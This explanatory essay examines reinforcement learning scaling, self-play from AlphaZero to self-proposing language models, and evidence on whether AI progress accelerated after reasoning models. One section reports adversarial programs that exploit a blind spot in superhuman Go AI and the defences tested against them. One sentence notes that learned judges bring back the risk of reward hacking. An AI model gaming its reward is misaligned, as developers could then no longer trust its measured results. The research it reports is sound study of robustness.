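In November 2025 Ord estimated that companies had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. He thought the gains that required little extra total compute would end after one or two more tenfold or hundredfold increases.

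He also estimates, with much less certainty, that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase to match one step between GPT generations, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining. He assumes, based partly on Jones's Hex experiments, that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. He then squares that figure because reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does. But in Jones's experiments, 10 times more training was worth 15 times more search. At that rate, 100 times more training is worth 225 times more inference compute, and squaring that reduces the estimate from a million to about 50,000.

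Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the absolute compute figures from the charts, and each slope depends on a handful of points from early models. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, the standard algorithm. If companies' methods have improved that much since o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute could now improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute did in Ord's comparison. But Khatri and colleagues measured ScaleRL's advantage in much smaller runs, so it may not hold at the scale companies use.

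### Longer reasoning or larger tasks

Ord also argues that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to reason at greater length. He made this case earlier in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, which compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only a little higher than its predecessor when both wrote answers of the same length. Letting it write about 30 times as much produced a much larger gain. Longer answers add to a company's costs every time someone uses the model, whereas training is a one-time expense.

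In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that rising costs have two causes with different implications: spending more on the same task and taking on larger tasks.

If a person earns $100 an hour and a model does one-hour tasks for $5 each, the model costs 5 percent as much as the person. A later model might do eight-hour tasks for $40 each. That is eight times as much per task but still 5 percent of the human cost, so a similar advance could follow without making AI less competitive. A company might instead get the old model to do two-hour tasks by spending $50 on each, which raises its cost to 25 percent of a person's. Gains of this kind can continue only until the model costs as much as the person.

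Greenblatt thinks most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. He expects a model's cost to rise in proportion to the size of the task up to some limit, after which extra compute helps less and less. In his view, better models raise that limit. He acknowledges that some advances, probably including the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, depended on spending more relative to human cost.

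Greenblatt drew his graphs with invented data, so they illustrate the distinction without showing which kind of progress dominated. One reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. Greenblatt warned in the comments on his post that the available cost data, from the evaluation group METR, record what happens when testers stop a model early. A model told to work within a small budget might do better, so the data can't settle the question.

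Epoch AI agrees with Ord that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but doubts that the extra cost will last. A model from April 2025 used roughly 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, while a model from December used 5 million to reach the same score. Tokens from the newer model cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months. That is about fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's general estimate of five- to tenfold.

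Falling prices help people who want last year's abilities, but the newest abilities can still be expensive at first. Epoch AI also cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones. Ord is therefore right that progress now depends more on inference compute, though his evidence doesn't show that the cost must keep rising relative to the value of the work.

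### How much a pass or fail can teach

One possible reason for low returns is that a pass-or-fail reward contains very little information. Ord sets out this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Information theorists measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the result of an attempt carries on average

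H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

For success rates of 50 percent and 1 percent, this gives

H(0.5) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit

H(0.01) = 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.081 bits.

A success that happens only once in 100 attempts provides 6.64 bits of information, but each of the 99 failures provides almost none because failure was so likely.

In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a correction at every token. Ord estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it, because a trained model can partly predict the next token. The table compares the information in 10,000 tokens, a reasonable length for one attempt at a hard problem around the time of o1.

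| Training signal | Bits from 10,000 tokens | Pretraining gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 3 bits per token | 30,000 | – |
| Pass or fail, 50% success | 1 | 30,000 times as much |
| Pass or fail, 1% success | 0.081 | 370,000 times as much |

The difference grows as tasks get longer. If an attempt takes a million tokens, pretraining on the same number of tokens provides at least 3 million times as much information.

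The calculation also shows an advantage of self-play, since an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50 percent, where each result gives the system the most information. AlphaZero also learned from its search at every move.

Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they don't measure how useful the information is. A pretraining token may reveal the wording of a careless internet comment, while a reward shows whether the model did what the developer wanted. The pass-or-fail results of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts contained at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet its AIME accuracy rose by more than 60 percentage points. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, pretraining had supplied about 8 million times as much information. A small amount of information can evidently change a model's performance a great deal if it indicates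 which of the model's existing skills to use.

The argument also doesn't explain the shallow slope by itself. If reinforcement learning always needed 30,000 times more compute for the same lesson, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply on a logarithmic scale. The curve becomes flatter only if the disadvantage grows during training, which may happen as attempts get longer. The first DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and the May 2025 version used about 23,000, which roughly halves the information per token.

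Developers can also provide richer rewards, such as partial credit or scores for individual steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the trade-off between better feedback and compute. Pass-or-fail rewards take little compute but give weak feedback. Rules that score more of an attempt give more frequent feedback, and learned judges can assess the reasoning itself but need extra compute.

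Ord suspects that the main drawback of so little information is a loss of breadth. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that nobody chose, while reinforcement learning may mostly improve its performance on the tasks developers select. If so, rising scores in mathematics and programming would be weaker evidence of a model's general ability than they were in the years of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

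### The size of the first step

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute the step to reasoning models was equivalent to. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model. They divided that figure by the compute of the reasoning model's predecessor and called the result the compute-equivalent gain.

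The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about ninefold on the GPQA Diamond science test. Estimates across several benchmarks and models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their predecessors.

Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute in that period at fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 1.7 years of growth and a hundredfold gain about 3.3 years. The step to reasoning models was therefore large for a single improvement, though much smaller than Go's departure from its old trend. According to Ho and Berg, the step was plausibly larger than the Transformer's contribution on the same benchmarks.

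The gain also varied by task. It was four times higher on a mock AIME exam than on GPQA Diamond for the same version of Claude. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and reasoning models were barely better than earlier models at creative writing or guessing where a photo was taken.

Ho and Berg attribute about half of Claude's gain to training and half to longer thinking, whereas Ord attributes most of it to longer thinking. Their disagreement is partly about what counts as longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so some of the gain that Ho and Berg attribute to training also comes from longer answers.

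The estimate is rough in other ways too. Ho and Berg had few models to work with, had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and didn't separate out other improvements in training.

### When fast growth meets the limit

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, predicted that the rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute would soon end. OpenAI had used ten times as much of this compute for o3 as for o1, which was released four months earlier. A company could keep up that pace only while reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning compute to catch up with the total within about a year and then grow at the same rate as the total, roughly fourfold a year.

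Tenfold growth every four months adds three tenfold steps a year, while fourfold growth per year adds about 0.6. If each tenfold step brings the same improvement, slowing from the first rate to the second would cut the pace of gains from scaling reinforcement learning to about a fifth of what it was.

Public estimates of the share differ enormously between models.

| Model | Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Estimate |
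|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Below 0.01% | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Below 1% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 100% | Ord, from an xAI chart |

The first two models had also learned from the written reasoning of other models, so their low shares are weak evidence of what it takes to advance the frontier. The two DeepSeek figures describe different models, but the lower one looks more reliable. Epoch AI assumed that R1's training generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's length limits capped R1-Zero's attempts at a total of about 210 billion tokens, so R1's additional training would have had to generate the rest.

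Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, only two months after the forecast, so at least one company reached the limit sooner than Epoch AI expected. In November Ord, judging from outside the companies, thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached it but were probably close. If he was right, the period of tenfold increases every few months ended around the start of 2026, and the share in later models can't have grown nearly as fast.

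If compute growth slows, progress may not slow as much. Epoch AI noted that better algorithms and training data may have caused much of the early improvement, and ScaleRL shows that changing the method can still raise the performance ceiling. Other constraints, such as a shortage of suitable practice problems, could also slow progress.

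## Where self-play works and how far it reaches beyond games

Self-play avoids the shortage of suitable practice problems because the opponent improves along with the player. If it worked as well in science or business as in Go, progress there would depend much less on human examples and much more on compute. So far, self-play has done best in games, and related methods have worked in formal mathematics and programming, where a computer can also check the result.

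### What the algorithm needs

AlphaZero's training needs a fast, exact simulator, both to play the games and to work out where each move in a search leads. If a simulator gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it gets an entire sequence of 100 steps right only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). A program trained on it would become good at a slightly different game from the real one. MuZero learned its own model for the search, but its training games still followed the exact rules.

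The result must also be unambiguous, though random scoring mistakes do limited harm. If a referee names the wrong winner in a random fraction *e* of games, a position with a true expected result of *v* appears to be worth (1 − 2e)v. When *e* is 0.1, for example, a value of 0.4 looks like 0.32. Better positions still look better than worse ones, so the program can make up for the noise by playing more games. Systematic mistakes do much more harm. If the referee always favours a certain style, the program learns that style, and more training reinforces it.

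Game results are most informative when the opponents are equally strong. Against an opponent rated 800 Elo points higher, a player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10²), or about 1 percent, so the player loses nearly every game and the results reveal little about which moves were better. Self-play solves this problem in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the program plays against a copy of itself. When both sides can gain by cooperating, however, the program may learn habits that work only with that copy.

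Finally, the task must be cheap to repeat. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, each starting from an empty board. For a task that costs $10 a trial, the same number of trials would cost $49 million. Many real tasks can't be restarted at all. For example, a company can't undo a failed product launch and try another from the same position.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI and DeepMind tried the approach on two much more complicated video games. Both games have an exact simulator and a clear winner, but players can't see the whole map and must act in real time.

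In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go. At each step, its network chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions without a tree search. It played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

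After ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

OpenAI's researchers had simplified the task by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and using handwritten rules to decide which items to buy. The program also earned rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources. Team members chose these extra rewards using their knowledge of the game, and Berner and colleagues report that the rewards were important for successful training.

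The simulator was also slow. Training games ran at about half normal speed and could last two hours, so OpenAI ran a very large number at once. This helped, but with diminishing returns. In early training, eight times as much data per update made learning only about 2.5 times faster.

Training OpenAI Five used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. A second run, which used the final design from the start, used only 150 and produced a system that won more than 98 percent of games against the original. Much of the first run's compute therefore went into training while people were still changing the program and the game.

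DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies. It relied much more on human games. It first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). This alone put it above 84 percent of ranked players. After reinforcement learning, it ranked above 99.8 percent of them.

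Random exploration wasn't enough to train AlphaStar, its researchers explain. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. It would have to find a precise sequence of thousands of actions by chance before aircraft improved its results. AlphaStar therefore started from human play, received some rewards for following human strategies, and was penalised for moving too far from human behaviour.

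In a smaller experiment, a version that made full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while one that used none reached 149. This suggests that an exact simulator and a clear winner aren't enough for a system to learn from scratch when useful strategies are hard to find by chance. The experiment used one map, one match-up and limited training, so it doesn't prove that learning from scratch is impossible.

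In StarCraft, agents trained by plain self-play also tended to forget how to beat older opponents, a problem AlphaGo Zero had avoided. In another small test, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as a mixture of self-play and games against older versions it struggled to beat. But its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the mixture.

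DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league. The league's main players faced current and past opponents, while other programs, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole.

| Feature | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 180 days over ten months | 44 days on 384 TPUs |
| Human games | None | 971,000 |
| Main human aids | Scripted purchases and extra rewards | Imitation and rewards for human strategies |
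| Opponents | Itself and older versions | A league of almost 900 saved players |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

Berner and colleagues suggest that their method can solve any two-team contest that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. That would cover many games but very little of the economy. Both projects also needed more human help than AlphaZero, so they replaced less human knowledge with compute.

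### A superhuman program that loses to amateurs' tricks

A program can reach superhuman strength by self-play and still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies.

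The adversary's training took about 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on expensive home computers.

The adversarial program wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It is otherwise weak at Go, and even amateurs can beat it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

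A Go expert among the researchers learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap, which would make a human professional almost certain to win.

Elo gives each player a single rating, and no set of such ratings can fit all these results. The adversary's 97 percent score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, but KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

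KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 a new version had won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against this version at 4,096 simulations.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly: KataGo's longer training on such positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a network built as a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's usual layers. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence.

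| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not make the program safe. All three of these adversaries still exploited rings of stones. Another adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the nine-round defender, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 simulations, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

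*ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining the two network designs significantly reduced the attack's success rate from about 70 percent. Tseng and colleagues note that this hybrid still misjudged some ring positions. They suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because it appears with different network designs. A program that plays only against opponents that evaluate positions the way it does may never see the positions that would reveal its mistake.

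Opponents therefore need to be varied as well as equally strong. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to provide that variety, but its games against the public didn't test whether people could learn to exploit it over repeated matches.

"Superhuman" in these cases means stronger than people in ordinary play, and a superhuman program can still make mistakes that a person would avoid. The rise in Go ratings was real, but it is weak evidence of how reliable a similar system would be when somebody is trying to make it fail. Defending against a known attack took little compute in these experiments, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the problem. But in the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

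### Proofs without an opponent

Formal mathematics has an exact checker, although it has no opponent. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, each command changes what remains to be proved, and a small trusted program verifies the finished proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, its adaptation of AlphaZero to mathematics.

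A game of Go always starts from the same empty board, and self-play generates every other position from there. Mathematics has no such starting point, so somebody has to supply statements to prove. For AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. The translations didn't have to be accurate, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem.

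AlphaProof also started with human knowledge. Its 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

In the main stage, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the translated statements. The network suggested commands and estimated how many more steps a proof would need, and a tree search used both to choose which commands to try. Lean checked the results, and the network learned from successful proofs and disproofs.

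AlphaProof loses one point for each step, which encourages short proofs. Some steps split a problem into parts, all of which need a proof. If one part needs three more steps and the other needs seven, AlphaProof values the position at −7, the score for the longer part, rather than −10, the total for both. This encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's main training stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, compared with about 7,000 for AlphaZero's Go training on much older chips. Like game-playing programs, AlphaProof improved as training went on, proving more of the test problems with less search.

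For especially hard problems, AlphaProof continues learning before it answers by generating simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem and training on them. This partly makes up for the missing opponent, because some variants are likely to be at the right level of difficulty. The table gives the results on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and on university-level problems from the Putnam competition.

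| Compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the first row to the last, compute rises 360,000-fold and the IMO score rises by 25.1 points, an average of about 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. An exact checker lets developers get more correct answers by using more compute, but the amount needed rises steeply.

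At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of extra training on each. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean, and a language model had proposed answers where a problem required one.

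AlphaProof depends more on problems written by humans than on human-written proofs. Other methods can also achieve such results, since general-purpose language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad a year later.

Competition problems draw on a fixed set of known concepts. Hubert and colleagues consider research mathematics a harder test because it also involves developing new concepts.

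### Language models that set their own problems

AlphaProof still needed people to supply its original problems, but some newer methods have a language model write its own. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model propose programming problems and solve them, and used Python to check the results.

Suppose the model proposes a program that doubles a number and adds one, and the input 5. Python runs the program and gets 11. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that produces 11. In a third kind of task, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs and must write the program. The system also runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a program with random output would have no single correct answer.

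The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If *s* is the share of successful attempts, then

proposer's reward = 1 − s, if some attempts succeed and some fail

proposer's reward = 0, if all succeed or all fail.

A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer a reward of 0.75, while one it gets right in seven of eight earns only 0.125. The reward therefore favors harder problems as the solver improves, but not impossible ones. It takes the place of the equally strong opponent in AlphaZero's training.

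Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written programming and mathematics problems. The table gives the average of the two scores for Qwen2.5-Coder models.

| Model size | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.7 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 40.2% | 50.4% | 10.2 points |
| 14 billion parameters | 40.1% | 53.3% | 13.2 points |

The gains carried over to mathematics, which the models hadn't practised. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent after training only on programming problems. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

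That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because most of the other models had trained on either mathematics or programming, not both. In mathematics alone, two of them scored above 44 percent. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which its developer had trained to follow instructions, averaged 46.7 percent. The result shows that problems a model creates for itself can partly replace human ones, but not that they lead to greater abilities than other methods do.

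Unlike AlphaZero, the models had also learned from large amounts of human text and code before this training began. Stronger models gained more from it. A weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written problems.

On problems like those it had practised, the 3-billion-parameter model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two were still improving. The run was too short to show whether a large model could keep improving for months. Variety seems to matter here, as it does in Go. The researchers normally showed the proposer its earlier problems and asked for something different. When they removed this step, the final mathematics score was five points lower.

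Mathematics problems in ordinary language are harder to check than programs. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to write such problems and another to solve them. They had no answer key, so they treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The problem-writer received the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers to a problem matched the most common one.

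R-Zero improved the models' scores at first, but as the problems became harder, the share of correct answers in its answer key fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. A solver that consistently makes the same mistake will reward itself for it, and self-play handles this kind of systematic error badly.

A third approach brings back a real opponent. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues had language models play simple games against themselves. After training only on a three-card version of poker, a model with 4 billion parameters improved by 8.6 percent in mathematics and 8.4 percent in general reasoning. A stronger model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained only about 2 percent. Self-play may therefore have developed mostly habits that other training can also develop.

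Researchers have extended self-play to tasks that are harder to check. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one copy of a model to answer questions with a search engine while a second copy writes the questions. As the solver improves, the second copy's reward for simple questions falls. This training needs no human-written questions or answers, but both copies depend on the information that the search engine finds. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the problem-writer and solver.

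These methods could make self-play useful for many more tasks, but they rely less on exact results, such as the wins and losses that made it work in Go, and a learned judge brings back the risk of reward hacking. The comparison with AlphaZero would be much stronger if an independent test showed steady improvement over many rounds.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect that AI systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and that human data will become a small part of the data they learn from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the high-quality human data that can improve their strongest models. They also argue that imitating people can't easily produce discoveries that people haven't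 made.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs and then generated about a hundred million of its own. The paper also describes possible future systems that would learn over months or years and judge their success by measurable results in the world. For example, a health assistant might use heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials might use a material's measured strength.

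If they are right, progress will depend more on access to places where AI systems can act and measure the results. This would change the inputs to progress, and it could speed up progress in fields where experience is easy to gather while leaving other fields far behind.

The clearest obstacle beyond games is how long rewards take to arrive. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates, each building on the ones before it. If each reward took a day to arrive, the same run would last about 28 years, however many attempts the developer made in parallel. OpenAI Five learned to take account of rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead, but the result of a medical treatment or a business plan may take years.

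Delay also makes experience less useful for current methods. In early tests of OpenAI Five, learning slowed significantly when the data came from a version of the network only about eight updates old. Using the same data two or three times could halve learning speed. Other algorithms can make better use of old experience, as EfficientZero does in Atari games, but developers would need similar progress on much less predictable tasks.

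Gathering experience can also cause harm because the system has to make mistakes. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but a medical system would harm patients if it learned by trying millions of bad treatments on them. Simulators can help, but only as far as they match the real world.

Many valuable tasks are also hard to score. A person's heart rate is easy to measure, but a lower one doesn't always mean better health. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could give feedback on whether the system is pursuing the right measurements. That would help correct bad rewards, but the system would again depend on human judgement, and the feedback may arrive long after the action it concerns.

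The strongest answer to these objections is that skills may transfer. A system might learn to plan, test ideas and correct mistakes in tasks with fast, exact feedback, then need only a little experience in slower ones. *Absolute Zero* and *SPIRAL* provide some evidence for this, since practice with programs and card games made models better at mathematics. But mathematics problems are also short and have checkable answers, so these results don't show that the skills carry over to running a company or developing a drug.

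Silver and Sutton accept that the physical world limits how fast experience can accumulate. They give the example of a new drug, which needs trials in people even if an AI system designs it. They suggest that such delays could naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

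## Whether AI progress has sped up since 2024

On most measures of mathematical and programming ability, AI has improved about twice as fast since 2024 as before. The speedup came at about the same time as reasoning models, but companies changed several things at once, so the cause is hard to establish. Slow experiments in the physical world, which Silver and Sutton expect to limit AI systems, have hardly affected these measures because nearly all the tasks run on a computer.

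### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. METR's time horizon is the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The other two were an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning programming.

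The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, *y* is ability and *t* is time in years. For time horizons, *y* is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Different for reasoning models, with a possible jump |
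| Line with one optional break | One or two lines | Constant, or changes once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, faster for larger *p* |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

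A more flexible curve can fit past data more closely even when it is wrong about the future, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the procedure. The main test was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

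Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear whether the rate rose once or is still rising. Separating the two kinds of model also relied on hindsight, because the distinction was made after reasoning models had proved successful.

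WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

### The jump and the slope

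Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among others. These two lines also show how much of the gain was a jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. The difference is 4.7 points. At the old rate, which is 6.4 points a year before rounding, that is

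4.7 / 6.4 ≈ 0.7 years of progress.

By 9 June 2026, the trend line for reasoning models had reached 162.0 on the ECI, while the old line would have reached 143.7 if extended to the same date. The gap of about 18 points equals 2.8 years of progress at the old rate. A quarter of it comes from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope. Reasoning models are therefore not nearly as far ahead of trend as AlphaGo Zero was, but the ECI covers many more kinds of task than Go ratings do.

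The old rate is uncertain. GPT-4 was so far ahead when it appeared in March 2023 that the best score rose by only 0.3 points in the following year. Over the next 12 months, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, not far below the pace of reasoning models. Fitting a single line to both years gives 6 points a year and hides this difference. Some of the speed-up may therefore have come from improvements that both kinds of model shared, such as better data or larger networks. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so these one-year rates are rough.

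### Why an earlier analysis pointed to April 2024

In an earlier analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. It dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released.

A likely reason is that the analysis required the old and new lines to meet, so it had no way to represent a jump. The two lines from the September 2026 analysis show what this does to the date. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points higher and rises 7.8 points a year faster. If we extend it backwards, it meets the old line

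4.7 / 7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

earlier, in February 2024. A sudden gain in September can therefore look like a change of slope in the spring. The rapid improvement of ordinary models during 2024 would also pull the date forward.

The date of the break was imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for some speed-up was firmer. The new slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the old one, and in 90 percent of the resampled datasets a model with a break fit better than a single line by a standard measure. Epoch AI also found a 40 percent speed-up in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024.

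### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a task, then tests whether AI systems can complete it. It fits a curve relating a system's chance of success to the human time. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

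METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it revised its tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time before revision | Doubling time after revision | Growth per year after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

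The revision made recent progress look faster mainly because METR changed the tasks. It expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

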